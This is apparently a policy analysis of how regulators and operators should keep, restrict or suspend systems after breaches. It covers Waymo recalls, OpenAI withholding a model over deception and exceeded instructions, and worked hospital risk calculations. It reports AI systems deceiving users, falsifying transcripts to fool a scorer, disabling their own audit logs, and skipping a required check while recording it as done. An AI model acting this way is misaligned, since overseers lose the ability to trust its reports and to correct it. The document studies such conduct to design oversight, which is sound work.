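The repair did not work well enough. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished the update, so on 9 November 2026 the NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

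In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, and it restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to the NHTSA. The cars later returned to freeways, and more of them drove into construction zones. On 11 November California's DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier corrections had not stopped the problem (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then left freeways in its other markets too, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

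Waymo announced two more recalls later that month, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs the traffic. As of 28 November, the freeway recall covered 4,488 cars and followed 11 cases in which cars entered closed lanes. Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo still had no final repair and that its cars remained off freeways. The cars continue to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

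### What the six questions recommend for each company

| Question | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can overseers see and halt it? | In doubt, since the DMV thought it had been misled | Yes |
| Independent evidence of benefit? | Much less than Waymo has now | Strong for city streets, weak for freeways |
| Restriction enforceable from outside? | Yes, but it would not have restored trust | Yes, since anyone can see a car on a freeway |
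| Worst plausible loss? | Deaths | Deaths |
| Alternative? | Human drivers | Human drivers, who crash more often on city streets |
| Concealed or repeated? | Concealed, according to the DMV | Repeated openly |

These answers support suspending Cruise and banning Waymo from freeways. Waymo's cars broke traffic rules, which are safeguards, but no public evidence suggests that the cars or the company concealed it. Waymo reported the faults, and cameras on the buses independently recorded the violations. A freeway ban also sacrifices little proven safety benefit, because the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer comes from other roads.

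The response to the school-bus violations looks too mild. Waymo's average safety record doesn't show whether its cars are safe around children getting off a bus, and a breach that continues for a year after an attempted fix should lead to a restriction. Austin's school district proposed one when it asked Waymo not to drive during the usual student pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, the NHTSA's head of defect investigations, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would comply. Such a limit would be easy to enforce, because anyone could see whether the cars were on the road at those times.

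Waymo could object that human drivers pass school buses too. Five of the six vehicles that illegally passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. Restricting Waymo's cars would also put more human drivers on the road. In Austin, Waymo has 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.25. If the restriction moved 100,000 miles of driving a month to average human drivers, it would cause one extra injury crash about every four months. This risk is a good reason to keep the restriction narrow, perhaps by covering only the streets that school buses use. It is a weaker reason to have no restriction, because a single fault in Waymo's software affects thousands of cars and the company has already had one chance to fix it.

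California now has more ways to respond proportionately. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the agency can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars enter an area closed for an emergency, depending on the circumstances. The rules also set standards for remote staff, which might help prevent mistakes like the one in January.

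### GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected it to work much better than GPT-6 Astra without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and stayed on sale.

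In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli noted that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions, and warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying fault.

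If GPT-6 Astra deceives people or exceeds its instructions much less often than its successor, OpenAI was consistent in keeping it while rejecting the successor. If the rates are similar, OpenAI needs another reason to treat the two models differently.

One possible reason is that withholding a model harms fewer people than withdrawing one. Nobody had built a business or a hospital procedure around GPT-6.1 Astra, and its potential users could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would force its users to switch, perhaps at short notice. A model in use also has a record in real conditions, while an unreleased one has only test results, which a model can sometimes game. Similarly, carmakers shouldn't sell a new car with a known brake fault, but when they find a fault in cars already sold, the owners often keep driving until the repair is ready.

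The opposite view is that deception by a model wrongs a person just as much whether the model is already released or about to be. A laxer standard for released models would also reward developers for releasing them before anyone had found their faults.

It is probably best to hold both models to the same limit on harm and consider the disruption from switching separately. The overseer of a released model can ask whether it would approve the release knowing what it knows now. If not, the disruption is a reason to stop gradually, as Califano did when he gave sellers of phenformin 90 days, but not to carry on indefinitely, because people can eventually switch.

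A model withheld from the public can still do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A developer that rejects a model for release should decide separately whether its own staff may keep using it, and with which permissions.

### A fixed rule or a judgement each time

A simpler policy would be to suspend every system that evades oversight, however useful it is. Staff could apply this rule in the middle of the night without estimating anything. Hospitals and companies would know to keep a substitute ready. The rule would not rely on figures that the evasion may have corrupted, and developers would find the threat of suspension more believable.

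The obvious objection to the rule is that evasions differ greatly. OpenAI's long-task model told its user that it was working around an automated check, while some of the ExploitGym agents falsified transcripts to fool a scorer. Suspending both systems in the same way seems crude. A defender of the rule can reply that it requires suspension but doesn't set its length, so the suspension in the milder case could last only a day.

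People would also argue about what counts as evasion. The label mattered in the wiki incident, which OpenAI disclosed late because it had classed the incident as misalignment. If classing a breach as evasion automatically shut down a valuable system, the operator would have a strong reason to call the breach something else or not report it. An outsider could classify breaches instead, which would help with mislabeling but not with breaches that nobody reports.

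Judging each violation separately lets the overseer use all the evidence and spare patients who depend on a system from losing it. The danger is that overseers will usually find a reason to keep a system they like. Giving the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from the system would help, but even an impartial judge may have bad evidence.

The quality of that evidence can decide which policy is better. Suppose 100 systems evade oversight and 20 of them are dangerous. Suspending a safe system does 5 units of harm, and leaving a dangerous one running does 40. A fixed rule suspends all 80 safe systems, so its mistakes do 80 × 5 = 400 units of harm. An overseer who judges each case and is right 80% of the time suspends 16 safe systems and misses four dangerous ones, for a total harm of 16 × 5 + 4 × 40 = 240. If evasion hides so much that the overseer misses half of the dangerous systems,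 the total rises to 16 × 5 + 10 × 40 = 480. With these numbers, the fixed rule is better once the overseer misses more than 40% of the dangerous systems.

The evidence improves during the investigation, which favours a fixed rule at the start and judgement later. Any evasion would automatically suspend the affected use for a short period, such as three days, while investigators copied the records and tested the shutdown. The overseer would then work through the six questions. The suspension would continue if the developer had not shown by the deadline that overseers could monitor and halt the system.

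Even three days without a system can be too long in an intensive care unit. The operator should list any exceptions to suspension before an incident, along with the manual checks that would replace the missing oversight. Someone who isn't responsible for the system's results should approve the list. An operator that has to use an exception twice for the same system should lose that exception, because by then the operator has had time to arrange a substitute.

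## A worked calculation for a hospital warning system

Whether to keep, restrict or suspend a system can depend on the undetected-failure risk, which nobody knows. An invented case shows how accurately a hospital would need to know that risk.

In this case, a large hospital discovers that its AI warning system has switched off its own audit log. The hospital has these figures, all of them made up:

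- The system reports that it averts 10 deaths a month. Hospital records that it can't alter confirm 6.
- It causes 1 death a month, because false alarms draw nurses away from other patients.
- A serious undetected failure would cost 200 lives. Its monthly chance is q. For example, the system might stop flagging one kind of infection, and nurses who trusted it might not notice for a long time.
- A restriction would keep 60% of the benefit, halve the known harm and cut q to a tenth. The hospital could run the system on fewer wards and have nurses check patients there by hand as well.

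Six deaths averted a month is a high estimate for one hospital. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a warning system that Kaiser Permanente introduced at 19 hospitals in California. The system averted an estimated 520 deaths a year, or about 2.3 a month per hospital (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.6).

A hidden failure that causes 200 deaths is also believable. In 2018 England's health secretary told Parliament that about 450,000 women had missed their final breast screening since 2009, and that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. Officials blamed a computer algorithm. Postelnicu's *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds* reports that an independent review later found ministers had acted on wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. review finds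 only 5K women missed breast screening* gives the review's figure as about 5,000 women, which means the first estimate was about 90 times too high.

### The two thresholds

The hospital can compare its options by the net number of lives each saves per month. Every term is measured in lives, so the calculation doesn't need the weights that multi-criteria analysis uses.

- **Keep:** 6 − 1 − 200q = 5 − 200q
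- **Restrict:** (0.6 × 6) − (0.5 × 1) − (200 × q/10) = 3.1 − 20q
- **Suspend:** 0

Doctors use the same method to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. They solve for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected results. *The threshold model revisited* attributes this approach to Pauker and Kassirer.

Keeping and restricting the system are equally good when 5 − 200q = 3.1 − 20q. That gives 180q = 1.9, so q is about 1.1%. Restricting and suspending are equally good when 3.1 − 20q = 0, so q is 15.5%. The hospital should therefore keep the system if q is below 1.1%, restrict it if q is between 1.1% and 15.5%, and suspend it if q is above 15.5%.

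| Monthly chance of serious failure (q) | Keep | Restrict | Suspend | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0 | Keep |
| 1% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0 | Keep, but only just |
| 5% | −5.0 | 2.1 | 0 | Restrict |
| 20% | −35.0 | −0.9 | 0 | Suspend |

Restriction is the best choice for a wide range of q, so the hospital needs only a rough estimate to choose it. Restricting by mistake also does less harm than keeping the system by mistake. The hospital loses 1.7 lives a month if it restricts a system whose q is really 0.1%, compared with 7.1 if it keeps one whose q is really 5%.

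### What moves the thresholds

| Change to the example | Keep below | Suspend above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 15.5% |
| Credit the 10 averted deaths that the system reports | 1.9% | 27.5% |
| Credit only 2.3, the average at Kaiser's hospitals | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Charge 1.5 lives a month for keeping the system | 0.2% | 15.5% |
| A serious failure costs 400 lives | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| The restriction only halves q | 1.9% | 3.1% |

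If the hospital believes the system's own count of averted deaths, it will tolerate nearly twice as much risk before restricting the system. Published results vary so widely that an optimistic count could seem plausible. *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reviewed research on AI that warns of sepsis and found reported relative reductions in deaths of 13% to 75%.

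The charge of 1.5 lives represents the harm done when tolerating a violation sets a bad example for other developers and models. It applies only to keeping the system, because a restriction is already a penalty. Nobody has measured this harm, yet the charge cuts the lower threshold to a fifth of its value without the charge. Even if q were zero, keeping the system would save only 1.9 more lives a month than restricting it, so any charge above 1.9 would rule out keeping it whatever the value of q. A hospital that includes such a charge should show the result with and without it.

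The restriction preserves 62% of the system's net benefit (3.1 out of 5), so it is worth using only if it leaves less than 62% of the risk. If the system could get around most of the restriction, the hospital would do better to choose between keeping the system without the restriction and suspending it, with the dividing line at 2.5%.

### What a clean record proves

The hospital can't observe q, but it can count the months without a serious failure. If each month carries the same chance q, independently of the others, the chance of n clean months in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest value of q that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, which appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

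q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n for large n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications in groups of more than 30 patients.

The hospital would need about 280 clean months, or more than 23 years, to show that q is below 1.1%. It would need only 18 clean months to show that q is below 15.5%. Two clean years would give an upper bound of about 12%, which is low enough to justify restricting the system instead of suspending it, but far too high to justify keeping it on the old terms.

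Months without a log don't count. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the hospital's system ran for 24 months but its log was off for the last 10, only 14 months count, and the bound rises from 12% to 19%. The hospital can then no longer rule out suspension as the best choice. It could count an unlogged month if some other record would have revealed the failure. For instance, the register of deaths would show 200 extra deaths in one month, but perhaps not 200 spread over several years.

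The answer therefore often depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that q is below 1.1%, it will fail, because no hospital has 23 years of records on a new system. If the hospital has to prove that q is above 1.1% before it may restrict the system, it will also fail, because a clean record can't show that a risk is high. The same evidence leads to restricted use in the first case and full use in the second.

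### Using a best estimate instead

A 95% standard of proof is demanding and may be wrong for a decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that decision-makers should consider every plausible value of a risk and how likely each one is, rather than rely on one cautious bound.

Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare and dangerous disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Averaging over all plausible false-positive rates for the test gave her a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. A doctor who instead used the rule of three, a cautious bound, for the false-positive rate would have put her chance at only 1.8%.

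The number of lives saved in the hospital example falls in proportion to q, so the hospital needs only the average of q's plausible values. That average depends heavily on what the hospital believed before it saw the record. If it first treated every value of q from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it would need 93 clean months to bring the average below 1.1%. With another common starting point, which statisticians also consider neutral, it would need only 47 clean months. Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should start from what they know.

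Suppose the hospital's experts think there is a 20% chance that q is 10%, perhaps because the system has learned to hide its mistakes, and an 80% chance that q is 0.1%, because the log failed for some harmless reason. The average is then 2.1%, which favours restriction. Nine properly logged clean months would bring the average below 1.1%, because a system with a q of 10% would probably have failed by then, so a clean record makes that value less likely.

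The whole reduction from 280 months to nine comes from the experts' opinion. They assumed, for example, that q can't be 2%, a value that nine clean months would do little to rule out. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that a fully specified starting belief can contain assumptions that nobody has justified. They suggest that an assessor state only what the evidence supports, such as "80% confident that the risk is below this level", and then calculate with the most pessimistic belief consistent with that statement.

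### Why many hospitals don't supply many records

A developer might offer to collect 280 clean months much faster by pooling records from several hospitals. If 24 hospitals use the same system for a year, they have 288 months of records, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 1%. The calculation is valid only if failures at different hospitals are independent. Hospitals that use the same model share its faults, and a single event can trigger a fault at all of them at once.

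The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was such an event for 24 American hospitals that used a sepsis warning model from Epic, a medical records software company. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. Total alerts per day rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

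The study didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate, so the increase in alerts doesn't show that the model failed. The change also varied more among the smaller hospitals, so alerts did not change in the same way at all 24. Pooled records help reveal local problems, such as a badly trained team or a faulty connection to the laboratory, but they are much less useful for detecting a fault in the model itself. If the model would fail at all 24 hospitals together, one failure would lead to deaths at all of them, and a year of clean records would count as 12 months instead of 288, which raises the bound from 1% to 22%.

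The danger grows with a supplier's market share. Epic's records software covers 56.9% of US hospital beds, according to *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026), but not every hospital with the software uses its warning models.

Results from different months at a single hospital can also depend on one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe software whose failures cluster because a first error corrupts its internal state or difficult conditions persist. They show that assuming independence sometimes makes a record look more reassuring than it is.

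An update can change q too, so months recorded under an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a calculation by the research organisation RAND that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Waymo's cars had covered almost that distance by June 2026, but the company had repeatedly changed their software.

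### The value of investigating first

The hospital could have engineers examine the model, restore the log and test the system on old cases instead of waiting for months of clean records. Suppose that this takes one month and reveals whether q is 10% or 0.1%, and that the hospital is planning for the next 24 months. Suspending the system causes 4 extra deaths during the transition, because nurses have come to rely on it.

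If q turns out to be 0.1%, the hospital returns the system to full use, which saves 4.8 lives a month. If q is 10%, restriction still saves 1.1 lives a month, whereas full use would lose 15.

| Plan | Lives saved if q is 0.1% | Lives saved if q is 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep for 24 months, no investigation | 115 | −360 | 20 |
| Restrict for 24 months, no investigation | 74 | 26 | 64 |
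| Keep while investigating, then decide | 115 | 10 | 94 |
| Restrict while investigating, then decide | 113 | 26 | 96 |
| Suspend while investigating, then decide | 106 | 21 | 89 |

The averages weight the first outcome at 80% and the second at 20%. The best plan's average is 0.8 × 113.5 + 0.2 × 26.4, or about 96.

Whether the hospital investigates matters far more than what it does with the system in the meantime. The best plan without an investigation saves 64 lives on average, and investigating saves about 32 more. The three plans that include an investigation differ by only 7 lives. This difference is small because the investigation is short, and an interim measure tends to last as long as the investigation does.

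Real investigations can be wrong, so 32 lives is an upper limit, as *Value of information* points out about calculations that assume perfect knowledge. If the investigation missed 10% of dangerous systems, restricting first would save about 89 lives. If it missed more than about 43%, the hospital would do better to keep the restriction in place even after an all-clear. An investigation that relies on the system's own account could easily miss that many.

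Health services face a similar choice about new treatments. Claxton and colleagues (2012) distinguish between approving a treatment while research continues and allowing it only within research. They argue that the stricter option can be right even for a treatment that looks worthwhile, if approval would make the research impossible or if adopting the treatment involves large costs that can't be recovered. A running AI system that can delete records might also make research impossible, which would be a reason to suspend it that the table doesn't include.

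### When the system gets round the restriction

The table is based on the assumption that a restriction cuts the risk to a tenth even when the system is dangerous. A system that has already switched off its log might evade the restriction too. Its q would then stay at 10% under restriction, and the hospital would lose 16.9 lives on average during the month of the investigation. Once the investigators found out, the hospital would withdraw the system.

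Restricting first now saves about 87 lives on average, slightly more than the 84 or so saved by suspending first, because the benefit of keeping a system that is 80% likely to be safe outweighs the risk of running a dangerous one for a month. Each extra month of investigation reduces the number of lives saved by 4.8 under restriction and 3.8 under suspension, so suspension is better if the investigation lasts longer than about four months. The break-even point falls to three and a half months if the hospital also counts the transition harm from withdrawing a dangerous system after restricting it.

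Leaving the system fully on during the investigation saves the most lives on average, about 89. Restricting it does worse, because a dangerous system would evade the restriction and a safe one would do less good. But this result depends on the experts' estimate of a 20% chance that the system is dangerous. At 20%, a month of full use saves 0.8 lives on average. Above 24%, it causes more deaths than it prevents, and suspension is better if the investigation is long enough. Few experts could tell a 20% chance from a 25% chance, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the difference. It would be better to look for a restriction that the system can't evade, such as having nurses check every patient on their old schedule whether or not an alert sounds.

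### What the calculation leaves out

The most misleading figure is probably the 20 lives saved by keeping the system without investigating. If q is 10%, that figure includes an average of 2.4 disasters in two years, which assumes the hospital would keep using the system after the first. If the hospital stopped using it permanently after one disaster, keeping it without investigating would save about 64 lives on average. Restricting the system during an investigation would still save about 95, so the ranking doesn't change, but the gap is smaller than the original figure suggests.

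The calculation also treats q as fixed, but a system might behave well only during the month of the investigation, and q might rise over time as nurses lose the habit of checking patients themselves.

Counting suspension as zero assumes that the whole benefit disappears when the hospital switches the system off, which may not be true. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes 11 hospitals where the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after they introduced a warning system. The researchers partly credited staff training and rapid response teams, which a hospital could keep during a suspension. If these account for half of the 6 averted deaths, the system itself averts only 3, and the hospital should keep it only if q is below about 0.4%.

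Averages also treat 200 deaths in one disaster as equal to 200 separate deaths over several years. A hospital might reasonably consider the disaster worse, since it could overwhelm the staff and destroy patients' trust. The hospital might also care who dies. The system may rescue mostly frail patients with months to live, while young patients could die if it fails to recognise an infection. Counting years of life instead of lives would reflect that difference, but some people would object that it values the old and the sick less.

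## Stopping a system that people depend on

Switching off a dangerous system can hurt people who have arranged their work or treatment around it. This one-off harm changes how operators should stop the system more often than whether they should, though they often give it as a reason to leave the system running.

In the hospital example, switching off the warning system caused 4 extra deaths while nurses readjusted. If the system causes 15 more deaths a month than it prevents, stopping it offsets those 4 deaths in about eight days. If it causes only 0.5 more deaths a month than it prevents, that takes eight months. Stopping is right in both cases, as long as the hospital would otherwise have kept using the system for longer than it takes to offset the 4 deaths.

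The two cases differ in how soon the hospital should stop the system. Waiting a month can prevent some of the 4 deaths only if the hospital uses the month to prepare. Suppose a month of retraining would cut the deaths to 1. Waiting would then save 3 lives, so it is worthwhile if running the system for that month would lose fewer than 3. The hospital should wait if running the system loses half a life a month, and stop it at once if it loses 15.

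Dependence also makes a system's hidden failures more deadly. If nurses have stopped checking patients themselves, more patients will die when the hospital switches the system off, but more will also die if the system misses an infection. The hospital therefore has a reason to reduce its dependence even if it keeps the system.

### Why stopping can do harm

Staff may have lost the skills that the system replaced. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what remains in an organisation after it withdraws an AI system, distinguishes this from a similar problem, in which staff can still do the job but their procedures rely on the system's output. Retraining solves the first problem, and rewriting the procedures solves the second. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how fast skills fade. An operator can check how much its staff's skills have faded by having them work without the system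 for a day and counting their mistakes.

A substitute may also be available to one customer but not to everyone at once. If 24 hospitals turn to the same older warning tool in the same week, its supplier may not have enough staff to install it.

Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If it is moving a hospital's records, for example, some patients may be left in neither database. Staff should prevent the agent from starting new jobs and, if it is safe to keep it running that long, bring the current ones to a point where a person can take over. If the agent has evaded oversight, staff should work out what is unfinished from records it couldn't change, because its own list may omit its mistakes. Users of Fable 5 had no time for a handover because Anthropic cut off access within hours of the government's order.

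### The 2023 cisplatin shortage

The best evidence on the harm from a sudden stop comes from cancer treatment. In November 2022, FDA inspectors found hundreds of bags of shredded documents at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant near Ahmedabad, India. The plant made more than half of the US supply of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that cost as little as $6 a dose. Intas stopped production voluntarily. No maker of cisplatin had a plan for such a stop, according to a hospital purchasing group cited in KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*. In 2020, Congress had given the FDA the power to require such plans, but the agency had not yet issued the guidance needed to enforce the requirement.

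The FDA announced a cisplatin shortage in February 2023. Demand moved to a related drug, carboplatin, which was also in short supply by April. In a survey published in June, 70% of academic cancer centres lacked enough cisplatin and 93% lacked enough carboplatin. One Virginia practice gave some patients with uterine cancer 60% of the best dose. KFF Health News expected the rationing to cause preventable deaths.

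Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania later found a much smaller effect. Among 11,797 adults with advanced cancers who began treatment during the shortage or in the year before it, use of the two drugs fell by 2.7% overall and by 15.1% at the worst point, in June 2023 (Raeke, 2024, *Generic platinum chemotherapy shortages did not increase deaths*). The researchers estimated that about 1,000 patients nationwide missed out on the drugs. Death rates were the same as the year before, over a median follow-up of 7.6 months.

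The study covered only advanced cancers. Doctors gave priority to patients they could cure, so patients with advanced disease were the most likely to lose access. But if some curable patients received too little of the drug, the study would not show the harm. Counting who received a drug can also miss doses that were reduced or delayed. The study's lead author, Jacob Reibel, said in *Why There's a Shortage of Chemotherapy Drugs* (Greenwood, 2026) that researchers still needed to examine long-term effects.

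The cisplatin shortage made some patients' treatment more expensive. In a study of head and neck cancer, 10% of the patients already on cisplatin switched to another drug, according to *2023 Cisplatin Shortage Tied to Use of Alternatives for Head, Neck Cancer*. One substitute, cetuximab, cost $2,607 per treatment, compared with $18 for cisplatin.

Other people worked hard to reduce the harm from this stop. Medical societies recommended substitutes, and the FDA allowed emergency imports from China. The FDA also let Intas resume exports of batches that had passed an independent review, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Balances Urgent Need For Platinum Chemotherapies* (2023). The shortage is therefore good evidence that a stop can do much less harm than feared when people have substitutes and help, but weak evidence about what happens without them.

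A warning might also have helped. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Cavazzoni Criticizes Plant Shutdown That Triggered Serious Cisplatin Shortage* reports that Patrizia Cavazzoni, the FDA's head of drugs, complained that a firm had suspended production without contacting the agency first. An AI operator should likewise warn the organisations that depend on a system before stopping it, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

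### The FDA's exemptions for banned factories

In 2023 the FDA banned two Intas plants from exporting drugs to the United States, but granted more than 50 exemptions at the same time. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2025 that since at least 2013 the agency had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients made at over 20 banned factories, nearly all in India. Inspectors had found contaminated drugs, dirty laboratories and falsified records at these factories.

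The FDA did little to publicize the exemptions. It named exempted drugs in its notices of import bans, with almost no explanation, and did not keep a full list. A 2012 law required it to tell Congress each year how it had relaxed its rules to prevent shortages, but it first mentioned these exemptions in 2024, in a footnote to a 25-page report. Janet Woodcock, who approved the practice as the FDA's head of drugs, told ProPublica that publicity would have caused "some kind of frenzy".

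The FDA didn't routinely test the exempted drugs or look for patterns in the complaints about them. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, which mentioned about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. These complaints don't show that the drugs hurt anyone, because patients can fall ill for other reasons and some other manufacturers' versions drew complaints too. The agency could have compared complaint rates for exempted drugs with those for the same drugs from other factories, which would at least have shown where to look.

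The Senate Special Committee on Aging says that in 2021 investigators traced a probable carcinogen in a widely used blood pressure drug to a Chinese ingredient maker operating under an exemption.

The FDA defends the exemptions by saying that they prevented shortages and that manufacturers had to do extra checks before shipping, sometimes using an independent laboratory or outside consultants. One former official argued that the drugs were safer than the state of the factories suggests, because they were tested more than usual. Woodcock said that the alternative might have been a completely unknown manufacturer.

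The first part of that defence is strong, since the cisplatin shortage shows that patients lose treatment when a major plant stops. The second part is weaker because the checks relied heavily on firms the FDA had banned partly for unreliable test results. At one Intas plant, inspectors wrote that workers "routinely manipulated" records. Woodcock conceded that regular FDA testing would have increased confidence in the drugs, but said it was expensive.

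Some exemptions also lasted for years. The FDA ended them when it no longer feared a shortage, not on a fixed date. ProPublica's list of exempted drugs shows that the Sun Pharma plant banned in 2022 and both Intas plants were still under bans and exporting exempted drugs in August 2025.

The FDA has since changed its testing more than its secrecy. In November 2026 it announced that it would test more prescription drugs, buying them from pharmacies and wholesalers and publishing the results. Manufacturers won't be able to choose the samples, which fixes a weakness. But the agency did not say how many drugs it would test, how often, or how it would choose them (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*). It still removes the names of drugs from inspection reports on factories with poor conditions (Nixdorf, Cenziper and colleagues, 2026, *We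 Know Where Our Food and Clothes Are Made*).

### Europe's postponements after Synapse Labs

European regulators handled a similar problem with clearer limits. Synapse Labs, a contractor in Pune, India, tested whether generic medicines release the same amount of active substance in the body as the originals. In July 2023, after inspectors found irregularities in its data, Spain asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to review the medicines it had tested.

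The agency examined more than 400 medicines. About 35 had enough reliable evidence from elsewhere, and in December it recommended suspending the others already on the market, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*. It had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients or failed to work. After some companies asked for a second look, it withdrew its recommendation for one medicine. The European Commission made the remaining suspensions binding on 24 May 2024.

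National authorities could postpone a suspension for up to two years if a medicine was critical in their country, for instance because patients had no alternative. The companies had to supply new data within one year, according to EMA's *Synapse*. If a company missed that deadline, an authority could still have months of the postponement left to find another supplier. Letting each country decide also kept exemptions narrow, since a medicine with no substitute in one country may have several in another.

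The EMA did not announce any extra testing of the medicines whose suspension it postponed. The lack of testing is easier to accept for medicines with no sign of harm than for drugs from a factory where inspectors saw what looked like metal shavings on the equipment. The FDA did require extra checks, but its exemptions covered the more dangerous problem and had no end date.

### Terms for a defensible exemption

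An exemption lets people keep using a product that would otherwise have to stop. The two drug cases suggest five terms for one.

| Term | Europe, after Synapse Labs | FDA import-ban exemptions | An AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Published a list of affected medicines and advice for patients | Published little, and kept no full list | Publish the breach, the exempted use and who approved it |
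| Narrow | Only medicines critical in a particular country | Selected drugs from each banned factory | Only uses with no workable substitute |
| Independently tested | New studies, but no extra tests announced meanwhile | Extra checks arranged by the manufacturer | Testers and test cases chosen by the overseer |
| Replacement plan | New data due within a year | Other suppliers, when the FDA could find them | A substitute, with a date and a person responsible |
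| Deadline | Two years at most | None | A date on which use ends unless someone renews it |

Publicity is the term regulators are most likely to resist, and their worry about panic has some basis. The hospital purchasing group Premier knew in December 2022 that the Intas shutdown threatened supplies, but delayed raising the alarm because it feared hoarding. A patient who reads that an epilepsy drug came from a banned factory might also stop taking it suddenly, which can be dangerous. But regulators can reduce that risk by publishing advice with the news, as the EMA did when it told patients to ask their doctors about alternatives. Secrecy prevents doctors from watching for problems and hospitals from looking for another supplier.

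The replacement plan is the easiest term to neglect, because an exemption ends the immediate emergency. In August 2026 two senators wrote to the FDA about a growing shortage of four cancer drugs, including cisplatin and carboplatin, and asked what checks would apply to emergency imports (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Cancer drug shortages worsen* (Jeffries, 2026) reported no relief by October. Greenwood traces the problem to hospitals that buy from the cheapest supplier without promising to buy a set amount, so that few companies can afford to make the drugs. Exempting a bad factory does not change how hospitals buy them.

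### Winding down an AI service

Suppose a city uses an AI service to decide 2,000 housing benefit claims a month, and an auditor finds that it has been skipping a required income check and recording the check as done. The city's remaining staff can handle only 500 claims a month. The city can add 300 a month to that number by hiring and retraining.

| Month | Claims staff can decide | Claims left over |
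|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 300 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 0 |

If the city stops the service today, 4,500 claims will pile up over five months. If it reduces the service in stages instead, a system known to have falsified its records will process those claims. The city has to decide which option does less harm, and it can make both safer.

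The city could stop the service and pay waiting families a provisional amount. Some payments would be wrong and the city would lose money, but families could still pay their rent. The fallback can be much cruder than the system it replaces, because it only has to prevent serious harm for a few months. But it must not depend on the same model. Suppliers with different product names may rent the same one, so the city should ask each supplier which model it uses.

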